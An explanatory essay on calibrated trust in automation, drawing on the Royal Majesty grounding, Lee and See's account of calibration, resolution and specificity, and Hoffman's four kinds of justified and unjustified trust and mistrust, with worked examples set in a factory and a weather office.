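# Justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in automation: calibrated trust as the aim of explanation

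## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a technical system that does part of their work, a more or less confident expectation that the system will do it well. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this trust in ships, aircraft and factories, and more recently in artificial intelligence. They care about it because it affects how people use a system, and because people sometimes trust a system that is failing or refuse to trust one that works.

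*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, gives examples of both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a failed navigation system until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### A ship and some paper mills

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by position data from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable separated about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates where a ship is from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't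 account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it kept steering as though the positions still came from satellites, and the ship drifted 17 miles west of its track. At 22:25 on 10 June it struck a shoal near Nantucket Island. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The crew missed many chances to catch the error over more than 34 hours, by NTSB's count (Lee and See give 24). When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second and from then on displayed SOL and DR, meaning that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they never saw them, although they read coordinates off the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed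 the true position where the ship ran aground, and NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage.

On the last evening, the chief officer picked up a radar echo that he took for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not see the buoy because of the glare of the setting sun, but he accepted the echo because it had appeared when and where the display led him to expect it. The second officer never found the next buoy, but he told the master that he had seen it. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

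The officers had grounds for their confidence in the GPS, although NTSB faulted their watchkeeping. It had worked reliably for three and a half years. When it had failed before, an alarm on the autopilot had sounded, so silence seemed to mean that the GPS was working. This time the alarm could not sound, because it compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Both positions now came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed almost exactly. In its finding on the probable cause, NTSB put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first, followed by poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

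Lee and See say much less about the paper mills, only one sentence with no figures, which they take from Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of workplaces that were bringing in computers. Mill operators who had spent years checking the pulp at first hand now had to judge it from data on a screen. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones's close re-reading of the book, collects Zuboff's descriptions of how the operators reacted, including a reference to their "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One remark she recorded, apparently a worker's, gives a reason for the mistrust and is more or less a request for an explanation: a person has to know what a number actually means before he can learn to trust the technology.

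The mills had the opposite trouble too. Some workers came to depend on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens, according to a review in The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. The same change of equipment can produce both trust and suspicion in people who work side by side, so it seems too simple to describe whole workplaces as trusting or suspicious.

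### Four terms

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, all work that a person would otherwise do. The definition covers an autopilot, a mill controller and an AI system that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray.

Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. People have reason to trust a system only when they need something from it and cannot foresee everything it will do.

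Some other writers define trust as an expectation about what another party will do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See call the most widely used definition. A few writers use the word for the vulnerable position a person is in after acting on that willingness. Lee and See keep to attitude because defining trust as the willingness or the act makes it hard to ask what else contributed to the act, such as a heavy workload or the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

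Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See describe people as either engaging a system or not, which they admit is a simplification. Reliance can be more limited, as when an officer leaves the steering to the autopilot but checks its position against a second instrument every hour.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. It is what people can count on the system to do for a given task in given conditions, and Lee and See treat it as another name for the system's capability. It can change greatly with the conditions. With its antenna connected, the receiver on the Royal Majesty could give positions accurate to within 100 metres. After the antenna cable came apart, the same receiver was eventually wrong by 17 miles. It became untrustworthy within an hour of the ship leaving port, but the officers trusted it as much as before.

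### Why trust and reliance come apart

People tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not, but trust and reliance do not always match. To explain why, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

The chain from belief to reliance might have run like this on the bridge of the Royal Majesty. An officer *believes* that the GPS has been accurate for years. From this and other experience he forms an *attitude* of settled confidence in the instrument, which is trust. He therefore *intends* to plot the ship's position by GPS and to keep the other receiver for emergencies. On the hour he reads the coordinates from the screen and marks them on the chart, and this *behaviour* is reliance. In his case each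 step followed from the one before, but other factors also affect intention and behaviour, and they can override trust.

A pharmacist with a long queue may doubt the software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If she has no time to look up each pair herself, she goes by what the screen shows, relying on the software without trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor described something similar in the mills, where workers were left dependent on a machine they did not trust.

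People can also trust automation without relying on it. A driver may fully trust his car's cruise control but leave it off on a short stretch of road because setting it is not worth the effort. Lee and See describe the general case, in which the effort of engaging the automation outweighs its benefits, and another in which operators trust a system and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

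How people use a system is therefore uncertain evidence of whether they trust it. The Royal Majesty's crew are known to have relied on the GPS, but their trust in it has to be inferred. The inference is a good one, since the officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS superior to the other instruments on board. Still, a crew that was merely tired or badly trained could have plotted the same wrong positions.

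Trust still deserves attention in its own right because, as Lee and See argue, people often have little else to go on. It guides reliance most when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, or when something happens that no procedure covers. AI systems are too complex for most of their users to understand fully nearly all the time.

### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance, or relying on a system when one should not. It can take the form of failing to monitor the system or of biased decisions, and both happened on the Royal Majesty. The officers missed the letters DR during their hourly readings, and the chief officer accepted a radar echo as his buoy. Lee and See add that misuse involves unintentionally violating a critical assumption. For the ship's officers, the assumption was that the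 positions came from satellites.

*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of a system that would help. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, and they put part of the blame on designers who overlook how rarely the event to be detected occurs. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 5 percent of the hours without one. In a thousand hours, operators will hear about 51 alarms, and 50 of them will be false. Operators who start ignoring the alarm are right that it is usually false, but they will also miss the real fault.

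Parasuraman and Riley also use the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who remain in it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Some of the NTSB's findings come close to describing abuse, though it did not use the word. The watch officers had once worked out the ship's position themselves but now only had to watch a display. Whoever installed the receiver had not connected it to the loud external alarm that would have alerted them.

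Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. Lee and See call the attitudes behind them overtrust and distrust. Both terms are part of their account of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

### What an explanation is

If people misjudge systems because they do not understand them, explaining the systems seems an obvious remedy. This is harder with AI than with older tools, because decision makers can follow a simple statistical model and defend its results to others but cannot do so with systems that have learnt from large amounts of data. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods for showing users how such a system works or why it gave a particular output.

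*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to tell whether explanation methods succeed, begins with the questions users have. Some are *global*, about how the system works in general. Someone using an AI system that screens loan applications might ask how it assesses applicants, and learn that it compares each one with past borrowers and gives most weight to debts and missed payments. Others are *local*, about a single decision. The same user might ask why the system refused a particular application, and learn that the applicant missed two payments last year. Users may also want to know what the system will do next, how to avoid its failures, and what to do when it gets something wrong.

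Hoffman and colleagues also hold that explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that its success depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. The same point applies to the receiver on the Royal Majesty, although it was not an AI system. The letters DR were an accurate but very short account of how the receiver was producing its positions. The officers knew enough to interpret the letters but did not take them in until immediately after the grounding, so the letters explained nothing to anyone during the voyage.

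When users do take in an explanation, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that a good one will improve their mental model, meaning their understanding of the system, and that a better model will lead to better performance and appropriate trust. Appropriate trust may mean more trust or less, whereas a company selling a product might prefer an explanation that simply makes people trust the product more. In the mills, more trust would have been an improvement if the controllers were as useful as Lee and See imply, but the officers on the Royal Majesty already had far too much.

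Hoffman and colleagues hold that an explanation should calibrate users' trust rather than simply raise it. Their user questionnaire includes the statement that an explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system, and they count both justified trust and justified mistrust as successes. This aim requires specifying what trust should be calibrated to, and how closely.

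## Calibrated trust from Muir to Lee and See

Research on trust in automation began with Bonnie Muir's doctoral work in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, according to a 2003 review for the agency that coordinates European air traffic (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*). In 1987 Muir published a paper on decision aids, programs that advise a person who then makes the decision. In her view, users would ideally not trust a good aid too little or a faulty one too much. She called adjusting trust in this way calibration. People calibrate a thermometer by checking its readings against known temperatures, and they can similarly check a user's trust against what the machine can do.

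### Trust between people as a model

Muir's 1994 model of trust in machines combines two accounts of trust between people. In one, the sociologist Bernard Barber describes trust as a set of expectations. People expect the natural and social order to carry on much as before, which Barber calls persistence. They expect technical competence from those who do a job for them, as a patient expects a surgeon to know how to operate. They also expect fiduciary responsibility, as a patient expects the surgeon to put the patient's interests ahead of her own.

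The other account comes from the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who described how trust develops in close relationships. At first it depends on predictability, because one partner has seen how the other behaves and can guess what they will do next. Later it depends on dependability, which people attribute to the partner rather than to particular acts. Faith comes last and extends to situations the couple has never faced.

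Much of this carries over to machines. A nurse who uses a program to calculate doses may first notice that its answers match her own, then come to think of it as dependable, and finally accept a dose for a rare condition she has never seen it handle. Zuboff found a similar order among the operators she studied, whose trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on faith. Fiduciary responsibility is harder to apply to machines because a dosing program has no interests of its own to set aside, though its makers do, and a user can reasonably wonder about theirs.

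### What Muir asked of designers

*Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) summarises four recommendations from Muir's 1987 paper. Designers should help users perceive how trustworthy a system is by training them in how it works and making its decisions easier to interpret. They should define the limits of the system's performance and show how reliable it is, so that users judge it by a realistic standard. The human should clearly have more authority than the machine over task decisions. Training should identify and correct the particular false beliefs that lead a user to trust the system too much or too little.

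This advice rests on the idea that trust can go wrong for different reasons. One operator may think that a controller works during start-up, though its makers never meant it to, and he needs a plain statement of its limits. Another may know the limits but be unable to tell how well the controller is working at the moment. More training won't help her much, but a better display might. Muir recommended making decisions easier to interpret some decades before explainable AI, and already saw calibration as the purpose.

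In 1994 Muir added that managers should introduce new systems carefully and limit early errors, because mistrust can form in the first period of use. She also thought mistrust was particularly hard to overcome when a system that users had trusted then failed. But if managers limit early errors by starting operators on tasks the system handles well, the operators see a better record than the system will have later, and may trust it too much.

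### The faulty pump

Muir and Moray tested her model in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), which reports two experiments on a simulated process-control plant. Operators supervised the automation, rated how much they trusted it, and could take over manually.

Operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Of the expectations in the model, competence came closest to what they meant by trusting a machine. With a few exceptions, their trust changed very little with experience, but any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even when the fault did not affect the plant's overall performance.

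A drop in trust after a harmless fault can be justified, because the fault can be an early sign of a harmful one. The drop would be an overreaction if all that mattered was the plant's output so far. When the antenna cable on the Royal Majesty separated, the ship was still almost exactly where the display showed it. An officer who noticed DR on the screen and immediately trusted the receiver less would have been right, hours before the error was large enough to matter.

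Muir and Moray also studied how far mistrust spreads. As Kelly and colleagues describe it, one pump in the simulated plant had a display that performed poorly but controls that worked well. Operators who saw the bad display also lost some trust in the pump's controls, but not in an independent component of the same plant or in other systems. Kelly and colleagues warn that mistrust that spreads like this can lead operators to monitor a good function needlessly and override its good decisions.

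By Muir's standard, the operators trusted the controls less than they should have, because the controls were competent. But someone who has just seen half of a component fail has some reason to doubt the other half, which may share a sensor or a careless manufacturer with it. The operators also doubted only the pump, which made them much more discriminating than people who distrust a whole plant because of one bad instrument.

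Operators in the experiments used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control where they did not trust it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Moray later argued that this reduced monitoring is often rational, since a system that seldom fails needs less frequent checks. He, Inagaki and Parasuraman proposed calling operators complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires, and sceptical if they check more often. Even the best rate of checking misses some faults, so one missed fault does not prove that an operator trusted too much.

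### Self-confidence and recent experience

John Lee and Neville Moray continued this work in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, and also studied operators' self-confidence. A dissertation with the same title as their 1994 article, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments on how operators' use of automatic controllers relates to their trust in them and their confidence in their own manual control. Trust alone did not account for reliance. An operator who only moderately trusts a controller may still use it if he thinks he would do worse himself, and a very skilled operator may switch off a controller that she trusts a good deal.

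Kelly and colleagues read the results as showing that faults in the system lower trust, while accidents that operators experience lower their self-confidence. Lee and Moray could predict from trust and self-confidence how likely operators were to take over from the automation, and in some cases their equation accounted for more than 80 percent of the variance. In their model, operators start each session with some level of trust, and after that only the one or two most recent experiences change it.

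That is an unreliable basis for calibration. Suppose a function gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and an operator judges it only by its last two answers. Both will be right 64 percent of the time, one will be wrong 32 percent of the time, and both will be wrong 4 percent of the time. The operator's trust will rise and fall even though the function has not changed.

One advantage of a short memory is that mistrust needn't last. In another process-control simulation, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found that faults abruptly reduced trust but that faultless performance afterwards restored it. Muir's warning that mistrust is hard to overcome may therefore be too strong, or it may apply mainly outside the laboratory, where a failure can have worse consequences than a poor score.

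### Trust on the diagonal

Lee and See brought these results together in 2004 and defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities. Most later work starts from this definition. They draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word other writers also use for well-founded doubt.

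On the graph, low trust in a poor system lies on the diagonal, just as high trust in a good system does, so calibration does not favour trust over mistrust. Kelly and colleagues had written a year earlier that a user can be "correctly distrusting" of an unreliable system.

A single point on the graph doesn't show whether a person can tell a good system from a bad one. Lee and See assess this with a second measure, resolution, which they take from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). Resolution is how precisely a person's trust differentiates levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust, as when someone trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a bad one.

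Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular part or aspect of the system. Trust has high *functional* specificity when it reflects what particular functions and modes can do, and low functional specificity when it reflects only the system as a whole. It has high *temporal* specificity when it follows capability from moment to moment, including changes that come from a new situation, and low temporal specificity when it follows only long-term changes. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers had low temporal specificity because it did not change when the GPS receiver lost its signal.

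Resolution and functional specificity overlap, but trust can be specific and still have poor resolution. A user may hold a separate opinion of every function, yet rate them all between "fairly good" and "good" when the functions range from excellent to useless.

None of these measures describes how trusting a person is in general. Lee and See report an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on complacency towards automation and then had them watch for its failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4 percent of the failures and those who scored low detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a topic for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to each system. If so, they would have both high average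 trust and good resolution.

### Three functions, one level of trust

An invented example shows why average trust can mislead. A program in a factory diagnoses faults in pumps, valves and sensors, which are equally common. It correctly diagnoses 95 percent of pump faults, 80 percent of valve faults and 50 percent of sensor faults, an average of 75 percent. Anna's trust in the program is 75 percent for every kind of fault. Ben's trust is 20 points too low for each kind, but he knows exactly which kinds the program diagnoses better than others.

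| Function | Right (%) | Anna's trust | Anna's mismatch | Ben's trust | Ben's mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump faults | 95 | 75 | −20 | 75 | −20 |
| Valve faults | 80 | 75 | −5 | 60 | −20 |
| Sensor faults | 50 | 75 | +25 | 30 | −20 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 0 | 55 | −20 |

Anna undertrusts the program on pumps and valves and overtrusts it on sensors. These errors cancel out, so her average trust equals the program's average capability, and a researcher who asked her only about the program as a whole would call her perfectly calibrated. Her resolution is as poor as it can be, because her trust stays the same while the program's capability varies by 45 points.

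How much this lowers Anna's accuracy depends on how well she diagnoses faults without the program, so Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence is relevant here. Suppose that Anna and Ben each diagnose 70 percent of faults correctly by themselves, know this, and use the program whenever they trust it more than themselves. Anna uses it for everything and gets 75 percent right. Ben uses it only for pumps and gets 78.3 percent right, even though his trust is too low on every function. Someone whose trust in each function matched its accuracy would use the program for pumps and valves, diagnose sensor faults by hand, and get 81.7 percent right.

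Ben would lose his advantage if both of them were right only 62 percent of the time by themselves, because Anna would then get 75 percent right and Ben 73. If Anna were right 85 percent of the time by herself, she would stop using the program and lose its help with pumps. Because her trust is 75 for both pumps and sensors, she misuses the program on sensors when she is less skilled and disuses it on pumps when she is more skilled.

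Temporal specificity also matters. Suppose the program diagnoses 90 percent of sensor faults correctly while the factory runs steadily but only 10 percent during start-up, and that half of the sensor faults occur in each period. A constant trust of 50 now matches the function's average accuracy, but it is too low during steady running and too high during start-up. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time by hand and always trusts the function at 50 will never use it. If she used it during steady running and her own judgement during start-up, she would diagnose 80 percent of sensor faults correctly instead of 70.

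The example also oversimplifies by putting trust and capability on the same scale. The axes of Lee and See's graph have no units. An operator who rates her trust at 75 out of 100 may not mean that she expects 75 correct answers in every 100, and the percentage of correct answers doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Judging whether a real person's trust in a real system falls on the diagonal therefore requires further assumptions about how to compare trust with capability.

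### Performance, process and purpose

People need information about the system to keep their trust near the diagonal. Lee and See sort this information by three bases of trust that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has achieved the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

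Lee and See then show that earlier accounts of trust, most of them about trust in people, fit the same scheme. The accounts discussed so far compare as follows.

| Account | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
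| Zuboff | Trial and error | Understanding | Leap of faith |

Some of these fit better than others. Faith goes beyond the evidence, so it corresponds only loosely to knowing what a designer intended. But the scheme does address the problem with fiduciary responsibility, because purpose concerns the designers' motives rather than the machine's. Lee and See think operators will often form a view about purpose only if someone has told them what the designers intended.

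People can also reason from one basis to another. An operator who watches a controller for a week may work out roughly how it operates, and one who knows how it operates can estimate how it will do in conditions he has never seen. Lee and See cite research on trust between people that found trust fairly stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. They expect trust to suffer when the bases conflict, for example when a system behaves in a way that doesn't fit its user's understanding of how it works.

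The Royal Majesty's officers based their trust mostly on performance, but a good record is weak evidence of what a device will do after a cable separates. The letters DR were information about process, and only that kind of information could have warned the officers before the positions became badly wrong. Most explanations of AI systems are also about process. If they help with calibration, they should help most when past performance is a poor guide.

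### How far later definitions agree

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined how researchers defined appropriate trust in papers from 2012 to mid-2022. Their search found 1,697 papers, and 65 met their criteria, which included defining or measuring appropriate trust or a similar concept. The most common related terms were "calibrated trust" (16 papers), "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). Warranted trust can also involve what causes the trust, but researchers often use such terms interchangeably.

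Mehrotra and colleagues sort definitions of appropriate trust into three groups. The first group compares trust with the system's performance or reliability, much as Lee and See do. The second compares it with the system's trustworthiness or requires that the person's beliefs about the system be justified. The third consists of formulas. In one experiment, participants decided how much to allocate to a system, and the researchers subtracted the ideal amount from the actual one, so that zero meant appropriate trust. Another paper defines appropriate trust as the fraction of tasks in which people used a correct prediction from the model or did not use a wrong one.

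That fraction measures something different from a position on Lee and See's graph. In the factory example, Anna follows the program on everything, so her fraction is 75 percent. An operator with the same skill and perfectly calibrated trust would ignore the program's diagnoses of sensor faults, half of which are right. That operator's fraction is also 75 percent, although she diagnoses more faults correctly than Anna. The fraction depends on what people do with each answer, and an operator who knows only that a function is right half of the time cannot tell which answers are wrong.

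To sort out the terms, Mehrotra and colleagues ask whether each one concerns a belief, an intention or an action. They place appropriate trust among the beliefs. In their definition, trust is appropriate if and only if

T(belief) = TW(agent),

where the left side is how trustworthy the person believes the AI system to be and the right side is how trustworthy it actually is. This has the same form as Lee and See's diagonal, but it isn't quite the same claim, because Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that people form on the basis of their beliefs. A passenger who believes the statistics on air safety and still can't bring himself to trust the plane has an accurate belief and too little trust.

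The confusion between trust and reliance dates back to at least 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke presented a study that, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability. Information about an expert system helped users to calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so their calibration hardly changed by the study's own definition.

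According to Ingram, de Visser and colleagues (2018) object to the attention that calibration gets because they think it treats machines as tools. They still consider work on calibration important, but think research on more independent systems should look at how to repair trust after a failure, as people do with a teammate. Repair also needs a standard for how much trust to restore. Capability is the obvious candidate, since fully restoring trust in a system that is still faulty would be overtrust.

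Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, still use Lee and See's term. They describe trust as calibrated when users' confidence tracks a system's actual capabilities and limitations, and they want schools to make this an explicit aim of teaching about machine learning. But they also credit Lee and See with defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, a definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that Lee and See quoted and decided against. After more than twenty years, researchers largely agree that trust should match what a system can do, but they agree much less on whether trust is a belief, an attitude, a willingness or an act.

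## Hoffman's four kinds of trust and mistrust

Robert Hoffman, a psychologist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, sorts people's attitudes to machines into justified trust, unjustified trust, justified mistrust and unjustified mistrust. He has kept these four kinds since at least 2009, although his view of calibration has changed in that time.

### Four forecasters and one radar program

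Suppose a weather office uses a program that estimates rainfall from radar echoes. In summer thunderstorms near the radar, its estimates agree well with rain gauges. In winter they can be far too high, because melting snow reflects the beam more strongly than rain does and the program counts the strong echo as heavy rain.

During a July thunderstorm, the program shows 50 millimetres of rain in an hour over a small town. Ines issues a flood warning because she has compared the program with the gauges in dozens of such storms. Karl, who covers the next district, sees a similar figure but ignores it because the program once misled him badly in winter, and his warning goes out late.

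On a January night with melting snow overhead, Tom accepts a radar estimate of 40 millimetres of rain and warns of a flood that never comes. Ruth sees the same estimate, but she knows that melting snow can make radar overestimate rainfall. She checks the gauges, which show 12 millimetres, and issues no warning.

| | Summer thunderstorm (program does well) | Melting snow (program does badly) |
|---|---|---|
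| Trust | Ines: justified | Tom: unjustified |
| Mistrust | Karl: unjustified | Ruth: justified |

Ines and Ruth have opposite attitudes to the same program, but each is right and has good grounds for her attitude.

### How the distinction developed

Hoffman, John Lee (of Lee and See) and colleagues set out the four kinds in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (2009), an essay on computer security. They wanted to know how people can keep working on a network that attackers may have corrupted. Simply encouraging users to trust such a network would be dangerous, because clever attackers keep it running so that they can alter its data unnoticed.

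In the essay, calibrating trust means finding the right shifts between the four kinds. Novices sometimes assume that computers are infallible. They can adapt to a human teacher's mistakes, but they get stuck when a computer gives them feedback that seems wrong. They may need help moving from unjustified trust towards justified mistrust. Experienced practitioners can become jaded, and are more likely to benefit from information that moves them from unjustified mistrust to justified trust. Tom needs to move down the right-hand column of the table, and Karl up the left-hand one. A training course that told everyone to be more careful with the program might help Tom, but it would increase Karl's unjustified mistrust.

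Hoffman and colleagues propose in "Mr. Weasley's Law" that workers develop both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust when they cannot see what governs a technology's activity. The law is named after a father in the Harry Potter books who warns his daughter about things that think for themselves but whose brains she can't see. Under a companion law, people who lack the information to explain a machine make up an explanation anyway. For example, Karl, who has never heard about melting snow, may have decided that the program exaggerates all rain.

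"Law" is a strong word for either claim. According to the essay's summary of the research behind them, people trust automation more when they understand what it does, why it does it and what its designers intended, and this understanding also leads to an appropriate level of trust. These two effects are different and can conflict. For example, information that only made Tom trust the program more would not help him in January.

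Later papers extended the four kinds of trust and mistrust beyond computer security. In *Trust in Automation* (2013), Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink examined how users can find out when to trust a machine, a process they called "active exploration for trusting". Hoffman's 2017 chapter, *A Taxonomy of Emergent Trusting in the Human–Machine Relationship*, distinguished several modes of trusting, such as trusting by default or in haste.

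*Metrics for Explainable AI* brought the four kinds into the evaluation of explanations. Hoffman and colleagues hold that an explainable system should enable users to know whether, when and why to trust or mistrust it. Users who mistrust it may decline to rely on it, or may rely on it with caution. For example, Ruth can still use the program's map in January to see roughly where something is falling, while ignoring its figures for how much.

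The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps the four kinds and adds an objection to the word "calibration". Hoffman and his co-authors say that the metaphor treats trust as a single state that develops towards one stable, ideal value, while real trust is more complicated and changeable. The objection works well against the comparison with a thermometer, which is supposed to stay accurate once adjusted. It is less fair to Lee and See, who want trust to differ between functions and to follow changes in capability from moment to moment. Their graph can show a separate point for each function and condition. But a researcher who asks for one rating of trust at the end of an experiment, and calls the result calibration, does treat trust as a single, stable state.

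Lee has moved in a similar direction. In *Trusting Automation*, he and Erin Chiou argue that the goal is to support a process of trusting by making automation responsive, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They are interested in how people influence automation as well as how automation influences people. Hoffman's four kinds concern only the user's side of that relation.

### All four kinds in one person

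Ruth was right to mistrust the program in melting snow, but she may be wrong about it in other conditions. Suppose she trusts its estimates for rain 200 kilometres away. The ground curves away beneath the radar beam, so at that distance the beam can pass over shallow rain, and the program will report a dry day. Suppose she also mistrusts the program over one valley where wind turbines used to produce false echoes, because nobody told her that the office installed a filter last year to remove them. If she also trusts the program in nearby thunderstorms, as Ines does, she has all four kinds of trust and mistrust in the same program.

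According to Hoffman and colleagues, people always have some mixture of the four kinds of trust and mistrust in computer systems. A user may trust a system for some tasks and goals and mistrust it for others, which Hoffman and colleagues consider undoubtedly the norm in complex workplaces. "Always" seems too strong, since a novice who believes that computers are infallible, as in their own earlier example, has no mistrust. People with some experience of a system probably do have a mixture, because few systems do everything equally well and few users know all the limits.

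A single score for Ruth's trust would hide this mixture, as Anna's average hid her errors in the factory example, and would be a poor guide to what she needs explained. An explanation that raised her trust everywhere would help with the valley but worsen her error about distant rain, and one that lowered it everywhere would do the reverse. She needs to know how high the beam is at 200 kilometres and that the filter exists, and these facts have little to do with how good the program is overall.

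This much is compatible with Lee and See's account, which could represent Ruth as four points on the graph. The disagreement would be more serious if trust and mistrust were separate attitudes rather than two ends of one scale. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites recent research suggesting that people can trust and distrust the same system at once, and proposes that this may be typical of people who understand accurately what a system can and cannot do. Ruth's case is not paradoxical, because her trust and mistrust concern different conditions. A forecaster who felt both about the same estimate on the same night would be harder to explain. Hoffman's division by task and situation neither requires nor rules out such cases.

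### Faith, haste and the certainty of failure

The four kinds differ in whether the attitude is trust or mistrust and whether it is justified. They don't cover how firmly a person holds the attitude, how quickly it formed or what conditions the person attaches to it. In the 2009 essay, Hoffman and colleagues call trust a family of relations and list some of them, with separate definitions for trust in people and in automation. The definitions for automation are roughly as follows.

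| Mode | What the user believes |
|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, or faith | The automation's actions are correct, and it can be directed |
| Sceptical trust | Some of its actions may be correct |
| Circumscribed trust | Its actions are correct for the time being, or for one class of functions |
| Contingent trust | Its actions are correct, depending on the circumstances |
| Swift trust | The situation is urgent, so its actions have to be taken as correct |
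| Antitrust | Some of its actions may be correct, but it is certain to fail and force a workaround |
| Swift antitrust | Any of its actions may be wrong, and it is certain to mislead |

Most of these modes can be justified or unjustified. If Ines trusts the program only in summer storms near the radar, her trust is contingent, and it is justified because she has the right condition. A forecaster who trusted it only on weekdays would also have contingent trust, but it would be unjustified because the condition is useless.

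Hoffman holds that trust in machines is always conditional, yet his list begins with unconditional trust. The two can be reconciled if, as the essay suggests, trust can seem unshakable and stay the same for a time but still depend on context. The Royal Majesty's officers might have described their trust in the GPS as complete. But it depended on the receiver having a satellite signal, whether or not they thought about that, and it presumably did not survive the grounding. Faith in this sense describes a user who isn't aware of the conditions their trust depends on.

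In the later taxonomy, *default trust* is trust in a machine that people have not examined. Hoffman and colleagues describe some users who believe a computer's statements because they come from a computer, and others who want empirical reasons first. The first group's trust may match what the machine can do, but they have not checked whether it does.

*Swift trust* forms immediately, based on authority or profession, or because there is no time for anything else. The essay counts the novice's belief that computers are infallible as an unjustified example. Urgency is a more doubtful basis for trust because it may only increase reliance. A forecaster with three minutes to decide on a flood warning may follow the program because she has nothing better, even if she trusts it no more than she did an hour earlier.

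*Swift mistrust*, which the table lists as "swift antitrust", forms when sudden events cast doubt on a machine or reveal a person's real intentions. The essay considers how the police might use it against organised crime, which depends on tight and secure networks of people. If the police could make one weakly connected member suspect the others, the mistrust might spread through the whole group. An attacker could presumably create similar mistrust in a weather office by corrupting a few radar images and letting the forecasters notice.

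The essay is least consistent about *antitrust*. Its main example comes from a study in which interviewers asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology. The forecasters often answered "Never!" immediately. Hoffman and colleagues read this as confidence, to the point of certainty, that the technology would "choke", frustrate them and force them to find workarounds. Elsewhere, though, they equate antitrust with unjustified mistrust. That doesn't fit the forecasters, who had probably seen their tools fail many times and had good reason to expect it again. The table's definition of antitrust also comes close to sceptical trust, which the essay equates with *justified* trust, because in both cases the user thinks that some of the machine's actions may be right and others wrong.

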